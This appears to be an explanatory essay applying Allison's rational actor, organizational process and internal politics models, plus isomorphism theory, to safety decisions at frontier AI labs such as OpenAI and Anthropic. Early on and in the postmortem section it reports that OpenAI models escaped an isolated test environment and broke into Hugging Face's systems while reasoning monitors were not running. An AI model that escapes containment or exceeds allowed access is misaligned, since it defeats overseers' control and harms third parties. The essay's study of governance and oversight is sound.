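# Explaining frontier AI lab decisions as strategy, routine, internal politics or imitation

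## The question, the companies and the evidence

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies decide when to release a model, which safety rules to adopt and when to hold back. Outsiders usually learn what a lab decided but not how it reached the decision. Scholars of organizations explain such decisions in four main ways: as deliberate strategy (the rational actor model), as the output of routine (the organizational process model), as bargaining among insiders (the internal politics model) and as imitation of other organizations (isomorphism).

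A hypothetical lab announces that its next model will come out three weeks late. Perhaps the executives calculated that a scandal over misuse would cost more than three weeks of sales. Perhaps nobody weighed the costs, and the tests required by the release checklist overran because the new model takes on longer tasks than the old one. Perhaps the head of safety wanted two months, the head of product wanted no delay, and they settled on three weeks because neither would concede more. Or perhaps two rivals had announced delays the month before, and the executives, unsure how much testing was enough, did what responsible labs now seemed to do.

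The press release would read the same whatever caused the delay, but how to get the lab to wait again depends on the cause. If the delay was strategy, a liability law or a nervous large customer would help, because either gives the lab more to lose by rushing. If it was routine, arguing with the chief executive may achieve very little, while adding a test to the checklist would slow every later model. If it was an internal bargain, a lot depends on whether the head of safety still has a job and a veto next year. If it was imitation, it may be best to put pressure on a different company.

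The delay is a safety-relevant decision, meaning a choice that changes the chance or size of harm from a lab's models. Such decisions also include releases, tests and changes to safety rules, and people far below the board can make them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 and advised that nobody needed to stop it. That advice was a safety-relevant decision, and the public does not know whether any director heard of it at the time.

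### Who can decide what

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since October 2025 the nonprofit has been the OpenAI Foundation, and the business has been OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. This power comes from special voting rights rather than the size of its stake, which was 26% when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27% and appoints no directors. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

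Most safety decisions never reach the Foundation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, has an internal Safety Advisory Group make recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approve or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversee the result. The group may recommend anything from approving a release to demanding stronger protections, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision with leadership. In ordinary cases, then, chief executive Sam Altman and the executives around him decide.

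The committee can halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. He also said that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which reports this testimony, also describes a stronger rule: on safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money. But OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions count as safety and security matters, which is a large gap because whoever classifies a decision also determines which rule applies to it.

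There are other reasons to doubt how independent this oversight is. Under OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee gets much of its information from the people it oversees. Not For Private Gain found no public sign, as of September 2026, that the committee had its own staff. The two boards also have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigners' page from October 2026, counts eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment to its board and the committee in September.

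Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, divides the power to choose its directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that it went public in November 2026 and that its suppliers Google and Broadcom were among the buyers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly own a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the choice of the other directors. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both arrangements. Public shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares as business partners. He also reports that if a majority of the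 founders cannot agree, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The special share disappears if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days.

The trust's power grew in stages. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* promised in 2023 that the trustees would pick a rising share of the board and eventually a majority. Anthropic announced that they reached a majority when they appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. The trust also has some say over safety. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, allows the company to proceed partly on the ground that its model adds little to existing risk. When the company does so, the board and the trust must approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since April 2026, the trustees can also request an outside review of the company's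 risk reports and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the trust would resist the founders much. On his reading of the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The careers of the four trustees Lichtenberg lists, in global health, national security, central banking and physics, fit that description.

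Two academics, Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that the difference between the companies' structures matters a good deal. OpenAI's directors can defend almost any profitable contract as income for the Foundation's charity, they say, whereas Anthropic has no charitable parent to fund and must defend a contract as good for safe AI. They add that the Foundation has few clear legal rules for balancing safety against income. This seems to conflict with the mission-only rule for safety matters, although both statements could be true if "safety and security" is read narrowly enough. A charter sets out who may decide, but executives at both companies seem to make most of the decisions that don't become public.

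At the other large labs, the parent company has final authority. Google DeepMind is part of Google and answers to Google's executives, who answer to Alphabet's board. At Meta, founder Mark Zuckerberg holds super-voting shares, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

### What the sources are likely to show

Almost everything known about these decisions comes from people with a reason to tell it one way. Company announcements favour strategy, because a company that explains itself will normally present what it did as a choice, with reasons. OpenAI's page on its structure describes nearly a year of "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain describes the same talks as the source of 20 concessions that the attorneys general won from the company. (The coalition regards the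 restructuring as a major loss for the public, so it has its own reasons to tell the story as a fight.)

*Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) provides some direct evidence that AI companies speak differently in public and in private. The study interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young AI companies. Many called "AI" a buzzword with no precise meaning but admitted to using it in their marketing because investors and clients responded to it. Inside their companies, they tried to keep to stricter scientific standards. These were small startups talking about marketing, so the finding applies only loosely to a frontier lab's safety announcements. Still, the audience clearly affects what companies say. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing, which the company wrote for investors, as playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay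 for safety.

Leaks and testimony tend to emphasize personal conflict, because people who leak have often just lost an argument and lawyers ask witnesses who lied and who wanted control. For example, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* says the central fight in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was over whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. A reader of the transcripts could easily conclude that personalities decide everything at OpenAI, but the trial also produced Kolter's testimony about the two delays, which is undramatic but specific and probably more useful.

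A postmortem, the review that a company writes after something has gone wrong, tends to explain the failure in terms of process, because its purpose is to find the step that failed and add a better one. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning had not run on the tests in question, which is a fact about procedure. If someone had asked for the monitors and someone else had refused to pay for them, we would not expect to read about it in a postmortem.

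Published policies make the labs look alike, partly because the law now requires similar documents from all of them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is designed to meet baseline requirements in California and the European Union. It is narrower than OpenAI's older framework. Not For Private Gain points out that the older text commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, while under the newer one OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input". Legal filings alone don't show how much of the similarity between labs extends to daily practice.

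The record is also incomplete. A release that goes through the usual checks on the usual day leaves hardly any documents, unlike a quarrel or a disaster, so the well-documented cases probably understate the role of routine. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) recommends judging AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That helps with the bias of announcements, but it does not by itself show which explanation is right, since the invented three-week delay was verifiable and fitted all four explanations.

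### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation supports an explanation only if that explanation made it more likely than its rivals did. Fitting the facts is not enough.

Suppose that routine and strategy start level as explanations of the invented delay, with a probability of 0.5 each. It then comes out that the lab released the model the day after the last test finished, although a rival had launched a competing product a week earlier. A strategist would probably have hurried. Say that this observation had a probability of 0.6 if routine set the date and 0.2 if strategy did. To update, multiply each starting probability by the matching figure and divide by the total. The new probability of routine is:

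(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

If the company's announcement also spoke of its deep commitment to safety, the probability of routine would stay at 0.75. Companies write this whatever the cause of a delay, so the statement has a probability of 0.9 under both explanations, and the two figures cancel out. This is how the calculation accounts for a source's bias. A statement that the source was equally likely to make under either explanation doesn't help us choose between them, even if it is sincere. We would learn much more from a company's admission that it was late because its tests overran.

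Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters. If they had been 0.06 and 0.02, routine would still have risen from 0.5 to 0.75. A surprising detail is therefore no better as evidence than a dull one unless it is more surprising under one explanation than under the other. A second observation as strong as the first would raise routine from 0.75 to 0.9 if it were independent, but two newspaper stories that rely on the same leaker count as one observation. The result also depends on the number of rival explanations. If all four explanations start at 0.25, and the other three each give the release date a probability of 0.2, routine rises only to 0.5.

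Strategy is the hardest of the four explanations to hold to this rule, because nearly any decision would have served some goal. For example, a lab might wait to protect its reputation or rush to protect its lead. But the probabilities of waiting and rushing must add up to one, so an explanation that fits both equally well can give neither more than 0.5. It will become less probable relative to any rival that gave the actual outcome a higher probability.

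In real cases the numbers are judgments, and reasonable people will disagree about them. More than one explanation can also be true at once. Executives may adopt a checklist for strategic reasons and find two years later that it is holding up a release none of them wanted to delay. When explanations overlap like this, the rule works better on a narrower question, such as why the delay lasted three weeks and not six.

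## Allison's three models of strategy, routine and internal bargaining

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers considered six responses, and at first most of them, including Kennedy, wanted to destroy the missiles with an air strike. Six days after he learned of the missiles, Kennedy announced a naval blockade instead. The blockade could stop further shipments but not remove the missiles already on the island. Allison used three models to explain why the United States chose it.

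In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1969) gives three answers, each from a different model of how governments act. He compares them to three guesses by someone who sees only the moves of a chess game on a screen. The obvious guess is that one player is moving the pieces according to a plan (the rational actor model). But the pieces might belong to several semi-independent organizations, each repeating its own routine (the organizational process model), or to several people who want different things and bargain over every move (the internal politics model).

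Allison expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971, and rewrote the book with Philip Zelikow in 1999, after the release of Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings. He called the internal politics model "bureaucratic politics" in the article and "governmental politics" in the book.

### The rational actor model

The strategy model treats a decision as a choice by the whole government or company. It assumes a single actor with consistent goals, who lists the options, estimates the consequences of each and picks the one that best serves those goals. To explain a decision, the analyst starts from what the actor did, looks for a goal that the action would have served, and shows why the alternatives would have served it less well.

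Doing nothing about the missiles in Cuba would have made later American warnings less believable. Diplomacy would have given the Soviets time to get the missiles working. An air strike would have killed Russians and invited an attack on Berlin. The blockade was forceful enough to show resolve, but it left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to decide whether to risk a clash. Any clash would have happened at sea in the Caribbean, where the United States was much stronger, and Kennedy could still escalate.

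The strategy model predicts that a lab's decisions will change when its incentives change. A lab should release sooner when a rival is about to take its customers, and test for longer when a new liability law makes accidents more expensive. Two labs with the same goals, information and market position should also make similar decisions, whoever runs them. Evidence against the model would include a lab's leaders knowing of a large change in their incentives and not responding, or departments working against each other, such as a sales team promising customers a date that the safety team's test schedule rules out.

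### Two labs that can delay or proceed

A lab's best choice usually depends on what its rivals do. The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argue in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that Allison's version of the rational actor model leaves out this kind of strategic interaction, even though it is the main reason for treating a state as a single actor. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, adds this interaction to the model.

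Suppose that two labs each have a new model ready and can either delay it for more safety work or proceed. The numbers show how much each lab values each result:

| | Lab B delays | Lab B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A delays** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A proceeds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B delays, A gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by delaying. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by delaying. Proceeding is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both proceed and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both delayed. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither lab can do better by changing only its own choice. The game is a prisoner's dilemma. An outsider who sees both labs rush can't infer that neither wanted to wait.

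Suppose the payoff for proceeding alone falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because a lab that does so has to pay for the harm it causes. If B delays, A now gets 3 by delaying and 2 by proceeding, so mutual delay is stable. It is also stable for both labs to proceed, because a lab that delays alone still gets nothing. If A thinks B will delay with probability p, delaying is worth 3p on average and proceeding is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so delaying is better only when p is above one half. With the original payoffs, proceeding was worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always one more than delaying, so A had no reason to delay even if it trusted B to. With the lower payoff for proceeding alone, a believable promise to wait can change what the other lab does.

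Repetition can also rescue restraint, even with the original 4. Suppose that after each round there is a probability q of another, and that each lab delays until the other proceeds, then proceeds for ever after. A lab that keeps delaying gets 3 per round. A lab that breaks ranks gets 4 once and 1 per round from then on. Delaying is at least as good if

3 ÷ (1 − q) ≥ 4 + q ÷ (1 − q),

which works out at q ≥ 1/3. This requires each lab to see what the other has done. It also requires executives who expect the contest to continue, and some people at frontier labs believe that one breakthrough could end it.

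Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest that ends. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms that promise to share extreme profits. In its notation, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

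Suppose the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know this. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own below 0.2, which makes winning worth less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so the runner-up does that. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by undercutting it. The leader therefore settles at 0.4, which is its lead divided by the enmity, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

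According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger of an AI disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Information about rivals can also increase it, which surprised the three researchers. These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome, each team chooses its safety level once, more care always means less speed, and a disaster hurts everyone equally.

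Other models relax some of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race takes many rounds, precautions lower a developer's payoff and slow it down, and the risk falls only on the developer who cut corners. This gives a selfish lab a reason to be careful that it would lack if everyone shared the disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high.

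Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace, which seems to contradict the finding that information is dangerous. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly. Continued restraint then depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up, as in the repeated game above. In a race with a single choice, there is no ongoing restraint to maintain, and knowing a rival's position mainly helps a team work out how much safety to give up.

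There is some evidence that people behave roughly as these models suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain this. But players in an experiment do not have to get decisions through a safety team, a product team and a release checklist, which may determine much of what a lab does.

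### The organizational process model

In this model the unit of analysis is an output, meaning whatever an organization's departments produce by following existing procedures. The model is based on bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people have too little time, attention and information to compare every option. Instead they satisfice, which means they stop searching when they find an option that is good enough.

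A safety team might need a filter that blocks at least 95% of dangerous requests. If the first filter it tries blocks 91% and the second blocks 96%, the team adopts the second. It never tests a third filter that would have blocked 99% at the same cost. The choice depends on the team's threshold and the order in which it tries the filters. Someone who assumed that the team had picked the best filter would look for an advantage that the second one doesn't have.

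Richard Cyert and James March applied this approach to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), and Allison borrowed heavily from them. Departments have conflicting goals but deal with them one at a time, so nobody has to settle the conflict. When something goes wrong, people search for a solution close to the symptom. They prepare for a few standard scenarios instead of estimating the probability of every possible event. They rely on standard operating procedures, which let hundreds of people act together without working everything out again each time.

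To explain an action with the routine model, an analyst identifies the departments involved, finds out what they were doing the day before, and shows how those routines produced the action. Leaders still make choices, but mostly from among the things their organizations already know how to do.

The routine model gives a very different account of the blockade. On this account, Kennedy chose it because the Air Force did not offer him the air strike he wanted, a "surgical" one on the missiles alone. Air Force planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, written for other contingencies. Their version included airports and storage depots as well as missile sites and needed at least 500 sorties. American manuals also classified the missiles as "mobile", so the planners assumed that some might be moved before the bombers arrived. In fact moving and reassembling them took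 six days, but nobody established this until the second week of the crisis, after Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

Routine may have shaped the blockade as well. Kennedy ordered the Navy to move its line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time to think. Allison infers from where sailors first boarded a ship that the Navy had left the line where it was, though he admits that this is partly speculation.

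Organizational momentum is the same process over a longer period. Once a project has staff, a budget and a schedule, it tends to continue even after its costs exceed its benefits. Allison expects sharp changes mainly after a dramatic failure, a long shortage of money or a sudden abundance of it, though even new money usually goes on things people already wanted to buy.

If the routine model fits a lab, the lab's next release will look much like its last one. Its evaluators will test for the dangers they already know how to measure, and dangers that no team is assigned to handle will tend to go unnoticed. The lab will add safeguards more often after visible accidents than in response to forecasts. A sharp change of course without a prior failure or funding shock would count against the model, as would a response designed from scratch for an unusual problem.

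### The internal politics model

The unit of analysis in the internal bargaining model is the result of bargaining among individuals. The model assumes that several people, whom Allison calls players, share power, disagree about what to do and care enough to fight over it. A person's job usually makes them a player and also shapes what they want. Each player has stakes in the result, including their view of what is good for the organization, the programmes they have promised to support, the welfare of their friends and their own career.

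A player's power depends on bargaining advantages such as formal authority, expertise, status and the support of others, on the player's skill and willingness to use them, and on what other players believe about both. A player who starts a dispute and loses will have less influence in the next one.

Procedure also matters, because it determines who takes part and when. Whoever writes the list of options has a particular advantage. A head of product who wants a four-week delay might present it between two extremes, releasing the model today and cancelling it. Executives who then picked the delay would feel that they had chosen freely.

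To explain a decision, the analyst works out who the players were, what each wanted, what advantages each had and how their moves combined. The decision may be one that none of them proposed.

In this version, the choice of a blockade depended largely on who took part in the discussions. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara first argued that the missiles barely changed the military balance. When he saw that Kennedy would insist on a strong response, he switched to the blockade as a fallback. The president's brother Robert compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor, and he led the discussions while Kennedy kept a campaign appointment in Connecticut so that the Soviets would not suspect anything. By the time the president returned, the advisers he trusted most, McNamara, Robert Kennedy and the presidential aide Theodore Sorensen, had formed a coalition for the blockade. The air strike's supporters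 included the military chiefs, and who they were gave him some reason to hesitate about it.

Sorensen gave President Kennedy a memo whose strongest argument was that an air strike could not be surgical. The Air Force's routines had produced this mistaken estimate. In Allison's process model, the estimate removed the air strike as an option, while in his political model it gave the strike's opponents a better argument.

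In a lab, the internal bargaining model predicts that the positions people take will depend on their jobs, or as Allison puts it, "where you stand depends on where you sit". Decisions should change when somebody gains or loses a veto, even if the market has not changed, and some should look like awkward compromises. Agreement among insiders from the start would count against the model, as would a policy that stayed the same after its main opponent left.

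Applying the model also takes more evidence than outsiders usually have. In 1971 Allison guessed that Khrushchev had gathered a committee like Kennedy's and named its likely members. Soviet records later showed that they had not been there. Anyone who reconstructs an argument inside a lab from leaks and a resignation letter will probably make similar mistakes.

The three models can also give different forecasts. In 1968 Allison used them to ask when North Vietnam would surrender. The strategy model predicts that a government will surrender once the costs of fighting exceed the benefits. The process model predicts a later date, because leaders learn about the costs from the armed forces, who tend to overstate their own performance. The politics model predicts surrender when opponents of the war gain power, since people who have tied their careers to a war rarely decide that it was a mistake.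 Allison had looked at five past surrenders, and none came when the costs first exceeded the benefits. Similarly, a lab with a risky product that is losing money might withdraw it when the losses appear, when they show up in the figures executives actually read, or when the product's main supporter leaves, depending on the model.

### What the critics say

The three models are less distinct than they look. Bendor and Hammond sort models of decision-making into twelve classes by whether they assume one decision-maker or many, shared or conflicting goals, perfect or limited rationality, and complete or incomplete information. Allison's rational actor model belongs in the simplest class, which assumes a single decision-maker who reasons perfectly and knows everything relevant.

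The other two models are hard to classify. The process model seems to describe people with limited rationality coping with an uncertain world, and such people could easily share goals. But Allison also gives his departments selfish priorities and an interest in controlling which options leaders see. The politics model needs conflicting goals, but Allison never makes clear how well the players reason, since they sometimes calculate shrewdly and sometimes misunderstand each other. Both models can therefore fall into the same class, in which many fallible people pursue conflicting goals with incomplete information.

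Routine and internal bargaining can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a lab's safety team shows executives only two of three possible plans, it may be following its usual template or trying to influence their choice. It would help to know whether the team leaves out options in the same way when it doesn't care which plan they choose.

Bendor and Hammond argue that Allison's version of the rational actor model is too simple to be a fair test of it. Real decision-makers have several goals, care about the future as well as the present, face uncertainty and expect their opponents to respond. A delay that hurts a lab's revenue this quarter might still make sense for its reputation over five years. Readers of *Essence of Decision* who concluded that strategy explains little had seen only a weak version of the model fail. I think this criticism is right about the book, but every extra goal or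 time horizon also makes it easier to fit the model to whatever happened.

The process model has a different weakness, which is Allison's assumption that simple rules produce simple, predictable behaviour. Bendor and Hammond show that they need not. For example, repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 3.7 × x × (1 − x) can produce numbers that look random, even though the rule never changes. Starting from 0.4, the results are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and so on, without ever settling down. A lab whose decisions are hard to predict could therefore still be following its procedures.

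Organizations can also be more reliable than their members. The US Navy had several teams work independently on a key component of its Polaris missile. If three independent teams each have a 50% chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Simon thought of routines mainly as a help, because they free people to concentrate on whatever is new. Following a routine is therefore not evidence that a lab decided badly.

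The politics model includes too many factors. Allison lists rank, skill, personality, friendships and personal obligations, and Bendor and Hammond object that "a model that includes everything explains nothing". They also distinguish disagreements about goals from disagreements about facts. Two executives may both want a safe product but disagree about whether another month of testing would find any problems. Evidence could settle that argument without anyone giving way, so a heated meeting does not by itself show that people were bargaining.

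Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the revised edition of the book leaves some of the original conceptual problems unresolved.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner had already attacked the idea that a president is one player among many in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). The president picks most of the other players, decides who gets to speak to him and can dismiss those who disagree. His advisers will therefore share his values more than a random group would. Robert Kennedy mattered in the crisis because his brother trusted him, whatever his official post. McNamara argued for restraint while his generals wanted to attack, so his post as defense secretary did not determine his position.

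Krasner also doubts that the Air Force's mistake changed the decision. McNamara and Robert Kennedy would probably have opposed the strike anyway. President Kennedy had learned to distrust military estimates after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and a blockade left him free to bomb later. The dispute is over whether he would have ordered the strike if he had received an accurate estimate, which no document can prove either way.

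Krasner accepts that organizations matter when the leader is not paying attention and when they carry out the leader's orders. But he thinks routines cannot explain sudden changes such as President Nixon's visit to China. He also worries that blaming the bureaucracy gives leaders an excuse, a concern that could also apply when a company blames a bad release on its process.

His objection partly applies to labs. If a chief executive appoints the head of safety and can fire them, the head of safety's agreement is weak evidence that anyone checked the decision independently. But Bendor and Hammond point out that a leader may have to bargain with subordinates who have powerful supporters outside the organization. A senior researcher whom rival labs are eager to hire is in a similar position. Bendor and Hammond expect subordinates who merely know more than their boss to use that advantage more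 quietly, for example by influencing which problems the boss hears about. Chief executives also answer to boards, so it matters who picks the directors too.

### Inferred goals and personal convictions

The most serious problem with the rational actor model is that nearly any decision serves some goal, so the model cannot be proved wrong if the analyst infers the goals from the decision. Allison concedes that an imaginative analyst can always construct a rationale for what a government did.

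The remedy is to establish the lab's goals from evidence other than the decision itself, preferably from before it was made. Suppose a lab's internal memo from January says it would give up 5% of its annual revenue to avoid a serious misuse scandal. In June its testers warn that releasing a new model is likely to cause such a scandal, and a delay that would prevent it would cost 2% of annual revenue. If the lab releases the model anyway, the explanation based on the memo has failed. An analyst could defend it by adding a secret goal, but would need evidence for that goal other than the release.

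Krasner's own explanation is open to the same objection. He says Kennedy rejected diplomacy because of his values, but much of the evidence for those values is the rejection itself. Still, he is right that a leader's beliefs can matter, and they don't fit neatly into any of the three models. In one variant of Allison's rational actor model, the leader's preferences stand in for the organization's, while in his politics model, a leader's beliefs are part of the "baggage" that each player brings to the job.

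It is more useful to treat the leader's conviction as a further explanation with its own predictions. If conviction explains a decision, the decision should match what the leader said or wrote beforehand, and the leader should stick to it even when it starts to hurt the lab. A different person in the same job, with the same advisers and incentives, should have chosen differently. Conviction is a less likely explanation if a successor keeps the policy, or if the leader's beliefs change shortly after the incentives do. It is most plausible where one person is hard to overrule, as Mark Zuckerberg is at Meta.

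Robert Kennedy believed that who was president mattered in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He later said of the fourteen people involved in the deliberations that if any one of six of them had been president, the world might have been blown up. He was not a neutral judge of his brother's decisions, but he had heard all fourteen argue.

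## Why organizations in one field imitate one another

Allison's three models explain a decision by one organization's goals, routines or people. They are less useful for explaining why separate organizations so often end up with the same departments, policies and job titles. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell addressed this question in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983). They argued that once organizations have formed a field, the people who run them paradoxically make them more alike by trying to change them.

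A field is a recognized area of activity and everyone who matters in it, including the organizations that make similar products and their suppliers, customers and regulators. The frontier AI field consists of the labs, the companies that sell them chips and computing power, the businesses that buy access to their models, several governments and a few outside evaluators. Isomorphism is the process by which organizations in one field come to resemble one another. DiMaggio and Powell trace it to three pressures, only one of which involves copying in the ordinary sense.

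### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

Coercive pressure consists of demands from those an organization depends on. For example, manufacturers install pollution controls to satisfy regulators, and nonprofits hire accountants because of tax law. Similarly, any AI company under the same laws as OpenAI has to publish something like OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, whether or not it is copying OpenAI.

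Mimetic pressure is the temptation to copy others when nobody knows what works. DiMaggio and Powell give the example of Japan, whose government sent officials abroad in the late nineteenth century to study institutions such as the French courts and the British navy, then built its own versions. Similarly, a lab that doesn't know how much testing is enough might copy a rival's list of dangerous capabilities.

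Organizations can also copy from outside their field. Anthropic calls its method of training a model on written principles "Constitutional AI". *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes the choice of the word "constitutional" as isomorphism, because it borrows legitimacy from established political institutions. But the word also set Anthropic apart from its rivals, so such borrowing can make labs less alike.

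Normative pressure comes from shared training and hiring. Harrison (2024) recounts in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* that Powell used to watch brightly dressed Yale students change in the bathrooms into white shirts and navy jackets before interviews with consulting firms, without being told to. AI researchers also carry habits from one employer to the next. Dario Amodei, for example, left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Normative pressure also comes from professional guides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on the common elements of safety policies, and another by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, on risk thresholds. Someone drafting a company's first safety policy would probably start with these.

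All three pressures can act on one decision. When the Reagan administration cut funding for public broadcasting, the New York television station WNET had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. It was unsure how to respond and hired consultants who gave many of their clients similar advice. They recommended a more top-down structure, which made the station look like any other broadcaster. Even someone with access to the meetings would find it hard to tell which pressure mattered most.

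### Which conditions the labs meet

DiMaggio and Powell also proposed hypotheses about when organizations will become most alike. The first is that the more an organization relies on another for resources, the more it should come to resemble that organization, and that a field relying on a few similar sources of support should become more uniform. The labs meet this condition only in part. They need money and computing power on a scale that few companies can supply, but the technology companies that fund OpenAI and Anthropic have little formal control over them. An investor can still make informal demands, though dependence on a supplier matters here only if the supplier cares about safety policy.

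The hypothesis about uncertain technology fits much better. Under it, organizations copy those they consider successful when they don't understand how their own methods lead to results. Labs can measure whether a model writes working code more easily than whether it is safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) suggests that defining, measuring and reducing the risks may require methods that do not exist yet. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) observes that people treat scores on standard benchmarks as evidence of safety, as one would expect if nobody had a better measure.

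Ambiguous goals should also encourage copying. OpenAI and Anthropic have to weigh a public mission against profit, and neither has a formula for doing so. Meta's goals are more conventional, so on this hypothesis alone it should copy less.

The last of these hypotheses is that organizations become more alike when they select staff by academic credentials and when their managers take part in professional associations. These conditions describe the labs' research departments well but may describe their sales departments less well, so a lab could share its rivals' ideas about testing and still have its own ideas about launch dates.

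In a 2023 lecture that reused the article's title, Powell limited the theory to cases where competition doesn't already explain the similarity. If competition is fierce and selects strongly for performance, organizations in the same niche become similar without the three pressures, because those that do things differently fail. Competition between labs is fierce, but customers mostly reward capable, cheap and reliable models. A company with a thin policy on biological weapons probably loses few subscribers over it. The theory should therefore explain similarities between labs' safety policies better than similarities between their chatbots.

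### Adopting a policy without changing the practice

Organizations that adopt a policy to look proper may not need to follow it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued this in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), six years before *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Public opinion, the law and the professions supply ideas about what a well-run organization has, such as a personnel office or a safety department. These things help an organization get money and trust, whether or not they help it do its work, and it looks negligent without them. A company puts up No Smoking signs partly to avoid looking negligent, even if nobody enforces them. It may commission economic forecasts "though no one may read, understand, or believe them", because the forecasts reassure investors and give managers an excuse if the plan fails.

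General rules often fit the actual work badly. Following them strictly would be expensive, but an organization that openly ignored them would lose legitimacy. Organizations respond by decoupling, which means adopting the formal policy while daily practice stays much the same. Managers leave the details to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data that would show whether the policy works. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect organizations in one industry to look similar on paper, differ a good deal in practice and keep inspection to a minimum. If a lab gave a critical outsider wide access to its systems, that would be evidence against decoupling.

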